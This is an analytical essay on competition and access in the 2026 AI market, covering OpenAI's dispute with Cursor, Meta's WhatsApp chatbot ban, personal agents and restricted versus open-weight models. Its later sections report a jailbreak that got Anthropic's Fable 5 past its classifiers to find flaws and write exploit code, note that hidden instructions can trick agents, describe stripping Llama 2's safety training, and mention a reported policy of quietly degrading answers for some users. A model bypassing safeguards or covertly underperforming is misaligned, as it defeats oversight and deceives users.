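OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, posted on 28 August, proposed to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November and to withhold future models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk took over, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*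 explains that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI also argued that it had to be more careful about who used Astra, its most capable model.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Users could still reach OpenAI's models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic, whose models Cursor's customers used much more, promised to supply more computing capacity for them.

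OpenAI let the November date pass and then reversed its decision in December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, also from Reuters, reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will keep OpenAI's models and gain Astra. In return, SpaceX accepted stricter rules on how it may use the models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the price.

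### When does it pay to shut out a rival?

Economists judge a foreclosure theory partly by asking whether the supplier would profit from cutting off a rival. The supplier would lose its profit on every customer it served through the rival, but gain profit from those who switched to its own product. If it earns *u* per customer through the rival and *v* per customer of its own product, cutting off the rival is profitable only if more than a share *u/v* of the rival's customers switch.

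Suppose OpenAI earned $5 a month from each customer who used its models in Cursor and $20 from each customer of Codex, its own coding tool. A cut-off would be profitable only if more than 25 per cent of the affected customers moved to Codex. That seems unlikely, because they could stay in Cursor and switch to Claude. The cut-off would probably have lost OpenAI money in the short run, which makes its distrust of Musk a more believable motive. But the calculation leaves out the long run, and OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its newest model from a competitor with the money to catch up.

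The result for Nvidia is different. If Hugging Face earned $100 a year from a company that ran its models on AMD chips, and Nvidia would earn $5,000 from the same company as a chip customer, shutting such companies out would be profitable if more than 2 per cent of them switched. Nvidia could instead slow support for AMD's chips, which would lose it hardly any sales on the site. These figures are also invented, but the real threshold is probably low too, because chips cost so much more than access to a website. The foreclosure theory is therefore stronger for Nvidia than for OpenAI, even though it was OpenAI that announced a cut-off.

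### Testing the remedies

Blocking a purchase is the most thorough remedy, because nobody has to monitor the buyer afterwards. Authorities have done this to Nvidia before. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose chip designs many of its competitors use. Next INpact's *Rachat d’ARM par NVIDIA* (2021) described objections from the British government, the European Commission and the FTC. The FTC then sued, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase in early 2022. The same objection applies to Nvidia buying Hugging Face, which its competitors also rely on.

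But officials can block a deal only if they know about it and still have time to stop it. They were too late to prevent Microsoft from gaining influence over OpenAI, and companies can complete licence-and-hire deals before officials ask about them. SpaceX completed its purchase about two months after announcing it. No merger law covers OpenAI's decision to stop supplying a customer, because that decision involves a contract, not a purchase.

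Huang's promises are access commitments, but at present they bind Nvidia no more than any other public statement. If the Justice Department wrote them into a settlement, a court could punish Nvidia for breaking them. The wording would still need work, because Nvidia could keep its promise not to require its own chips while making rival chips run slowly. A better commitment would require Hugging Face to give rival chip designers the same technical information it gives Nvidia's engineers, on the same day, and would bar its staff from passing on what those rivals reveal. Someone would have to monitor compliance for years, as the Technical Committee does in the Google case.

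Under a non-discrimination duty, OpenAI would have had to supply Cursor on the same terms as similar customers unless it had a good reason to refuse. American antitrust law rarely imposes such a duty, so a legislature would have to create it. OpenAI's reason was not weak, since xAI had admittedly broken its terms. A regulator might have let OpenAI cancel, or might have told it to offer stricter terms first. The companies agreed on stricter terms themselves in little more than three months. But SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion when it agreed to buy Cursor. A start-up with no rich owner and no other good model to sell could not have waited that long, so a legal duty would help it much more.

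Separation would remove the motive for foreclosure. Under the version Narechania and Sitaraman prefer, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to choose between cloud computing and AI models, and presumably sell their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 this would have cut off both developers' largest source of money. By late 2026 it would do less damage, because Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public in November, more than three times what the three cloud partners had invested by January 2025. Separating chips from model-sharing sites would stop the Hugging Face purchase without a trial about its effects. Separating models from coding tools looks like a mistake for now, because it would force OpenAI and Anthropic to sell two of the products that compete most directly with each other.

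### Do large partners help challengers?

The companies' best defence is that newcomers need rich partners to challenge established firms. Ferguson wrote in the same 2025 statement that AI may be the greatest challenge to large technology companies' dominance since they achieved it. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI become the first serious threat to Google's search business in many years. Anthropic took money from Amazon and Google and became OpenAI's closest rival in revenue. If the FTC had stopped these investments in 2023, the market for frontier models might well be more concentrated today.

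This defence is convincing for Anthropic partly because its two cloud partners compete with each other. Anthropic could compare their prices and chips, and neither could stop it from using the other. OpenAI was in a weaker position until Microsoft relaxed its exclusive rights. The investments don't seem to have held either developer back, but a contract with an exclusive supplier might have.

SpaceX can make a similar argument, since it entered the market for coding tools against four stronger competitors. But Cursor was already competing with them as an independent company that offered everyone's models before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX has promised to keep offering other companies' models. If it breaks that promise, Cursor will be a better-funded competitor, but developers will no longer be able to use it to switch between companies' models without changing tools.

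The defence does not work for Groq, because Nvidia was the dominant company in AI chips and Groq was one of the start-ups trying to take customers from it. Nvidia could still argue that its sales force will bring Groq's designs to more customers, and that investors back new chip companies partly because they hope for such a payout. Even if both points are true, AI chip customers would not gain another independent supplier.

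## WhatsApp's ban on rival AI assistants

OpenAI and SpaceX settled their dispute over access themselves, but when Meta barred other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp, competition authorities ordered it to let them back in. Merger control would not have helped, because Meta already owned both the messaging app and a chatbot and only had to change the app's terms.

### What Meta changed

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, an interface Meta launched in 2018. An airline can use it to send boarding passes, for example. The API's terms did not restrict general-purpose chatbots until October 2025. People could message ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia on WhatsApp like any other contact. Meta had encouraged such services and given some of them technical help, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes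 Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

Meta had also begun installing its own assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp in March 2025. On 15 October it banned any company from the interface if its main service there was AI. The ban applied to newcomers at once and to existing services from 15 January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. An online shop could still use another company's model to answer its customers, because it was not selling AI.

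The first order against the new terms came from Italy. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025), officials had been investigating Meta since July for giving its assistant a more prominent place in WhatsApp than competing services. They added the new terms to the case in November, and on 24 December ordered Meta to suspend them immediately. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, issued a similar order on 12 January after complaints from the chatbot companies Luzia and Zapia. Türkiye's authority later did the same.

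The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December. It sent Meta formal charges in February (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026) but did not issue an order until June.

### A fee in place of the ban

Meta replaced the ban with a per-message fee, first in Italy and then, on 4 March 2026, in the rest of the EU. The Tech Portal's *EU orders Meta to grant free WhatsApp access to rival AI services* (2026) puts the fee at roughly €0.049 to €0.132, depending on the country. A user who received ten replies a day would cost the chatbot's owner between €14.70 and €39.60 a month. A ChatGPT subscription costs about $20 a month, and most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so few companies could afford to offer an assistant on WhatsApp at that price.

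Meta told Brazilian officials that it would charge $0.0625 per message, the same as for marketing messages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*. But unlike marketing messages, a chatbot's replies are something the user has asked for. CADE linked the fee to constructive refusal to deal, in which a company sets terms so costly that they work like a refusal. In April, CADE upheld a fine of 250,000 reais, roughly $50,000, for every day that Meta failed to comply.

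The Commission reached the same view of the fee. Meta offered temporary free access and then free access up to a limit, but the Commission accepted neither. Its order of 9 June, announced in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its yearly turnover and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. On Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, the daily penalties could reach $27 million, far more than the Brazilian fine.

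Charging Meta AI the same fee would not have made the arrangement fair, because Meta would have been paying itself while the other companies paid a competitor.

### What an authority must show before it has proved its case

Interim measures are orders that bind a company while an investigation continues. To impose them, the Commission must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken EU competition law and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission had used this power only once before under the current regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

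| Authority | Start of the process | Order | Days from start to order | Days from Meta's new terms to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 25 November 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 29 | 70 |
| Brazil | 21 November 2025 (complaints) | 12 January 2026 | 52 | 89 |
| European Commission | 4 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 187 | 237 |

Even the slowest of these took about six months, while more than five years passed between the complaint in the American search case and the first limits on Google's contracts. The Commission is slower than Italy largely because it follows most of the steps of a full case before it can issue a temporary order, including access to its files, written replies and a hearing. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, written in February 2026, predicted that a proposal to reform the regulation would come later in the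 year, perhaps with shorter procedures.

Regulators most need to act quickly when a market may tip, meaning that one product's lead attracts so many more users that competitors can't recover. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, gave this as her main reason for acting early. She argued that authorities had sometimes acted too late in other digital markets, and that the market for AI assistants might tip before the investigation ended. She also stressed that the measures only required Meta to go back to what it had been doing.

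Let *p* be the chance that Meta's conduct proves illegal, *H* the harm from waiting if it does, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary order if it doesn't. Acting early is better when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C/(C + H)*. If the harm would be €500 million and the unnecessary order would cost Meta €50 million, the authority should act even if the chance is only 10 per cent. The law is more cautious, because it requires an apparent infringement however large the possible harm. But it rests on the same difference between the two mistakes, since Meta can survive three years of lost fees but a judgment can't revive a start-up that has closed.

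The evidence that this market was about to tip towards Meta is weaker. The Turkish authority found that Meta AI had quickly reached more WhatsApp users than some competitors that had been on the app much longer. That shows the advantage of being built into WhatsApp, but not that Meta was winning the wider market, where ChatGPT had built its huge audience mostly outside the app. The case for urgency is stronger for small services built around messaging apps, since the Turkish authority thought that access to WhatsApp might be close to indispensable for them.

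### Meta's defence

Meta denies that anyone needs WhatsApp to reach customers. AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* quotes Meta's argument that people can get AI assistants from app stores, websites, operating systems and other companies' products. This is true of ChatGPT but much less so of a service like Luzia.

The argument may matter more in the final decision than it did in June. Under European law, a dominant company usually has to start supplying a competitor only if the competitor can't do without the input. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*, by the lawyers Robert Klotz and Lucia Rama, explains that an authority can more easily challenge a company for withdrawing access it has already given. Even so, Klotz and Rama expect the outcome to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to other assistants and whether losing access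 to it eliminates effective competition.

The distinction between refusing and withdrawing access may also lead companies to keep new platforms closed from the start, because that would be safer than opening one and finding it hard to close later.

Meta also says that chatbots overloaded a system it had not designed for them. Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) quotes Meta's complaint of a "strain on our systems". This complaint is hard to reconcile with the technical help Meta had given to AI companies. CADE considered it and concluded that excluding every outside AI tool would be disproportionate. A limit on traffic, for instance, would have dealt with an overload without removing the smaller services.

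Meta's best argument is that other businesses would pay for OpenAI's free access. A spokesperson said that a small French bakery paying to take croissant orders on WhatsApp would end up covering OpenAI's bill, according to The News International's *EU says Meta Platforms WhatsApp AI fee breaches antitrust rules, orders rollback*. The order does give OpenAI the same free access as a start-up. Meta's last offer, free use up to a limit, would have avoided that, though it would have been expensive for any start-up that outgrew the limit. A fee based on the cost of carrying the messages would be easier to defend than the marketing rate, and the final decision could still allow one.

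### The position in late 2026

In October the Commission published the full text of its order. It rejects Meta's arguments about necessity, technical strain and the fee, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta said in June that it would appeal, which it can do at the EU's General Court before the main case ends. The order lasts until the Commission decides that case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

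In Brazil, CADE issued its order in January, and a federal court suspended it soon after. CADE (2026) reports that the court later lifted the suspension and found the order reasonable and proportionate.

These orders restore access but do not give rival assistants the same prominence in the app as Meta AI. Meta AI still has its own icon, and in Türkiye users can't remove the icon and Meta AI also answers from the search bar and in group chats. People have to look for any other assistant themselves. Google's default contracts for search had a similar effect.

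### From chatbots to personal agents

WhatsApp is one way to reach an AI assistant, but the next dispute may be about assistants that people use to reach other services. In 2026 six companies released or promoted personal agents, which can shop, send emails and book restaurants for their users. They are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot.

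The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, examined this market in its November 2026 report *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun, who co-wrote the report, argues that AI models are now so interchangeable that developers are looking for other ways to keep their customers. An agent that knows a person's tastes, has deals with their favourite brands and can act through their bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to leave than a chatbot.

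Most people can switch chatbots by opening another web page, but someone who has connected twelve accounts to an agent might need ten minutes to connect each one to a new agent. Switching would then take two hours, and the new agent would still have no information about them. A slightly better competitor won't seem worth the trouble, so the first agent's owner can let quality slip or add charges for some time before customers leave.

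This would also give the owner power over sellers. If an agent booked rooms for a third of a hotel's guests, the hotel could hardly refuse to pay the agent's owner a commission. Colville (2026) adds in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that such an agent could favour advertisers, help sellers set prices based on what they know about each buyer, and choose what news people see.

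According to both articles, the owners of existing platforms are likely to win unfairly by building agents into products that people already use. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that are tied to their maker's assistant. Meta has put Muse into WhatsApp and Instagram. Anthropic and OpenAI have nothing comparable, and must persuade people to connect the accounts they have with competitors.

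Von Thun proposes four remedies:

- Competition authorities should stop large technology companies from favouring their own agents.
- Interoperability rules should make it easy to switch between agents.
- Legislators should ban invasive surveillance.
- The law should oblige agents to act in the interests of their users and not their owners.

The first two are market-based regulation, and the WhatsApp case is a working example of the first. Interoperability would need care, because a user's preferences can be copied to a competitor but bank logins shouldn't be. The other two would protect people even if a single company won. The duty of loyalty would be the hardest to enforce, since nobody sees all the options an agent rejected. Regulators could test an agent's loyalty by asking it to book a hotel from a list where they already know the best choice, then checking whether commissions changed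 its answer.

### Does the Digital Markets Act cover AI?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or abuse, so the DMA could provide some of these remedies without a long antitrust case.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) did not obviously cover Meta's ban. WhatsApp is a designated service under the DMA, but the duty to open messaging apps is meant to let people on different apps message each other. A chatbot that connects through WhatsApp's business interface is not another messaging app. That may be why the Commission used ordinary competition law instead.

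The DMA goes further for phone operating systems, requiring a gatekeeper to give other companies' services free access to the same features its own services use. In July 2026, a month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission issued binding measures specifying what Google must do for rival AI assistants on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. These requirements are a version of the non-discrimination and interoperability rules that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend for AI.

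The DMA is harder to apply to the agents themselves. It covers virtual assistants, which it defines as software that handles requests and gives access to other services. It does not name chatbots or agents, but this definition describes a personal agent well. But the law presumes that a company has an entrenched position only if the service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. An agent released in mid-2026 could not meet that test until the end of 2028. The Commission can act sooner if it carries out a market investigation and shows that a company is likely to become entrenched.

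Gatekeepers must also get users' consent before combining personal data from a designated service with data from their other products. This applies to an agent that draws on dozens of Google services. The rule may not change much, though. An agent that can't read its user's calendar is of little use, so most people will probably consent.

### Is it too early to regulate agents?

Security is a more serious objection to admitting outside agents than it was to admitting chatbots on WhatsApp, because those chatbots saw only the messages that people sent them. An agent with access to someone's accounts can be tricked by instructions hidden in an email or web page, and might then forward private messages or spend money. Each outside agent that a platform admits gives attackers another target. The DMA lets gatekeepers take necessary and proportionate steps to protect an operating system. A platform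 owner could use that as a pretext to exclude rivals, so its own agent should have to pass the same security tests as theirs. The owner's agent isn't necessarily safer. Von Thun notes that Meta's former security chief called Muse an "insane" privacy risk.

Agents can make far more requests than people do, so a platform that had to serve them all for free would have good reason to object to the cost. Here too, a fee that covers the cost and applies to every outside agent would be reasonable, provided that officials can check the figures.

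The best argument for waiting to write rules is that competition among AI agents is strong. Von Thun accepts this, and no company had an obvious lead in late 2026. The WhatsApp case also suggests that authorities can react within months if a platform owner starts shutting rivals out, so writing rules in advance is less urgent.

But officials could act that quickly only because Meta had let other assistants in and then banned them. This meant officials could order Meta to return to its old terms. If Google or Microsoft never gives competing agents the access that its own agent has, there will be no earlier terms to restore. An authority would have to meet the stricter test for a first refusal of access and then design the terms itself, which takes much longer. For agents, access rules such as those the Commission has set for Android are therefore likely to matter more than emergency orders.

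## Restricted models and open-weight models: who may use the strongest AI

In 2026 the developers of frontier models began withholding their most capable systems from most customers, because they feared that criminals or hostile states would use the systems to break into computers. Other developers publish open-weight models that anyone can use. Restricting a model makes misuse harder, but it lets a company or a government choose who benefits. Publishing a model's weights removes that power, but the developer can't take them back if the model proves dangerous.

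### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic had built it as a general-purpose model, and its programming skill also made it exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

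Anthropic therefore chose a small group to use the model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover it.

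By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders shared much of the benefit, because everyone who uses Windows or Linux is safer once the developers fix its flaws. But a company that searches its own private systems keeps the benefit to itself. The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks* reports that large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, while banks in the euro area had no access to the model.

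European officials objected, including Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, who wanted all relevant institutions to have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). it-daily's *Banks worried* adds that an American company that decides which region's banks may use such a tool also influences economic and security policy.

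In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the group, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Officials including David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

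### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for Glasswing partners. Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help an attacker. Anthropic made them block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

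Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everybody.

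The government had seen a report of a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the source as Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, but it also sells its own AI models. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

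Anthropic then repeated the test on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that every model tested could write code to exploit the flaw, even Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension took nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and outsiders could not compare it with the government's evidence.

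The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department send a company a private letter requiring a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but had never before used one to cover all foreigners.

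The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). John Coleman of the free-speech organisation FIRE complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked". The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he did not like "the government picking the customers".

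The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

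Nobody had been hurt when the suspension was imposed, so it was not harm-based regulation. It also differed from the usual advance safety rule, because no published standard specified how serious a jailbreak must be before Anthropic would lose the right to sell a model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, stress that informal negotiation ended the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The suspension was also uneven, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Anthropic's newest models were unavailable.

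The best defence of the order is that no legislature could have acted within three days of a release. If Amazon's technique had unlocked all of Mythos's abilities for anyone who copied it, losing a product for 19 days would have been a small loss by comparison. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find such a universal jailbreak. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute to set out the process.

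A shared standard would also need a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it goes beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would give officials a much clearer basis for a decision, but established companies are drafting it, so officials would need to check that newcomers can afford to be tested against it.

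### GPT-6 Astra and Google's cyber models

OpenAI limited its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it did so because Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own safety rules.

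OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of "alpha testers" had access to its full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them.

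OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it aims to equip trusted defenders before attackers can use AI on a large scale. According to Fortune, it also regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The two aims are compatible, but a company that wants large contracts has a reason to call its largest customers the most trustworthy. Outsiders can't rule out that this affects OpenAI's choices while its list of trusted defenders is secret.

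Google restricted access too. In July it reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners without publishing how it chose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says early access to the model's successor gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit the new abilities. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes checks meant to keep partners' use defensive. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September.

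| Restricted model | Month in 2026 | First users | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, after the suspension | June | More than 100 American organisations | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | June | A small group of vetted partners | OpenAI and the US government |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July | Governments and trusted partners | Google |
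| GPT-6 Astra, full hacking abilities | September | "Alpha testers", including the US government | OpenAI |

Restrictions can be narrow. By late November, security teams and life scientists could apply through verification programmes for Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, which cost about two-thirds less than the April preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same model with safeguards that limit it in risky areas. Fable scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research and Mythos 75.3 per cent, so ordinary customers lost very little. A limit of this kind is much easier on a small company than a model that only its largest competitors may use.

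### How open weights limit a monopolist

Cheaper competitors limit what the leading companies can charge, even if their models are somewhat weaker. Open-weight models limit prices further because many cloud companies can run the same model and compete on price. Suppose a server that can run a strong open model rents for $20 an hour and produces 10 million tokens an hour at full load, so that each million tokens costs $2. If a closed model costs $40 per million output tokens, the basic price of Mythos 5.2, its owner must persuade customers that the extra quality is worth $38 more.

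The second protection is that nobody can withdraw an open model. Fable's customers lost access within hours, and Cursor's users spent the autumn not knowing whether OpenAI would cut them off. A company running an open model on its own computers would have kept its model either way. Export controls also work poorly against published models. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports, which its successor abandoned, covered the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published ones.

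These protections are limited by the lag behind the leading models, and running costs can also be an obstacle. A hospital that rented the server in the example around the clock but kept it busy only 2 per cent of the time would pay $100 per million tokens. The closed model, at $40, is cheaper whenever the server is busy less than 5 per cent of the time. Small users therefore need a cloud company that shares servers among many customers, though they can switch to another host without changing models.

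Open-weight models also depend on a few rich funders. A developer that gives its model away can't recover the training cost by selling it, so it needs other income or patient investors. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have paid for some of the best-known open models, and any of them could keep its next one private. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

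### Sacks's charge against two closed companies

In July 2026 David Sacks, who a year earlier had praised the healthy competition in AI, accused two companies with closed models of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. The motive is plausible because, in the server example, removing the open model would free the closed company from competing with a $2 alternative. A law could remove open models without mentioning open weights. If it required developers to monitor every user, or to recall a model after a serious fault, nobody could legally publish weights.

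There is some evidence that closed companies use their position against competitors. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, gives an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could secretly make its product's answers worse when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. It changed the policy after researchers objected.

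Anthropic also privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would override state laws on disclosure, testing and incident reports. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it would let developers pay their own evaluators and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. The provisions Ramzanali and Lenhart describe would protect all developers from regulators, including those with open models. The bill therefore shows that Anthropic lobbies for its own interests, but this is a weaker claim than the one Sacks made.

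The events of June also count against the charge. The government's restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies objected to how the government decided who could use their models. Anthropic wants any rules to apply equally to all frontier developers, but this does not fully answer Sacks, because the same rule can be easy for a closed company to follow and impossible for an open one. Still, a rule may be justified even if it helps the company that proposes it. The useful question is whether the rule limits a dangerous ability wherever it appears, or limits publishing models as such.

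### Konwinski's research commons

Konwinski shares the worry about a few companies controlling AI, but he does not want unconditional openness. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He objects that private companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work with the strongest models and which research they may do. He calls this a "permissioned frontier".

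Konwinski compares open AI to the early internet. Vint Cerf helped design protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee made the web a system anyone could build on. Konwinski argues that large telecom and computing companies would have preferred closed systems, and that whole industries grew up because the internet stayed open. The comparison is good on innovation but weaker on danger, because a web protocol does not by itself find flaws in a bank's software, as a strong AI model might.

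He proposes a research commons, an institution outside the frontier companies where leading scientists would have large-scale computing, access to the best models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He also argues that more people should study the risks because "safety is error correction", as in aviation and medicine, where specialists improve practice by openly challenging one another's assumptions.

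Konwinski concedes that such a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. If it had $1 billion to train a model that cost the leader $10 billion, it would have to wait about 27 months for the cost to fall far enough, assuming costs keep halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI found. A commons that tried to copy the leading products would therefore be a weak competitor. It could do more by testing the companies' models, developing safety methods and training people outside those companies, which is closer to what he has in mind.

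Much of this work does not require publishing weights. Approved researchers could study a dangerous model on the commons' own computers without being able to take a copy. They would still need the companies' permission unless a law or funding contract required the companies to take part. If the commons relied mainly on donations from a few AI companies, it would have the same weakness as other open projects.

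### When a published model turns out to be harmful

A developer has little control over an open model after publishing it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in a collection of web pictures used to train the open image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. It recommended that people stop distributing versions of the model without added safeguards. The company Runway took down its copy in August 2024, but other copies remained online. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Fable for everyone on the day it received the order.

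Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training in Meta's open Llama 2-Chat model for less than $200. Classifiers like Fable's don't help, because they run alongside the model on the company's computers, and anyone with the weights can run the model without them. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore judge the model by what it can do without safeguards.

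Anthropic's June tests suggest that the followers are close behind in ordinary hacking skills. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 matched Fable both in finding Amazon's flaws and in exploiting the one that Fable had exploited. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. The tests covered only a few simple flaws, and they are not evidence that criminals have used Kimi this way. Amazon's technique had also unlocked only a small part of what the underlying model can do. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

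Anthropic's later results show how quickly a restricted ability can spread within one company. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to vetted organisations, scored 61.7 per cent. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off. Only those safeguards kept this ability from the public. If open developers reach the same level, their models will have no equivalent protection.

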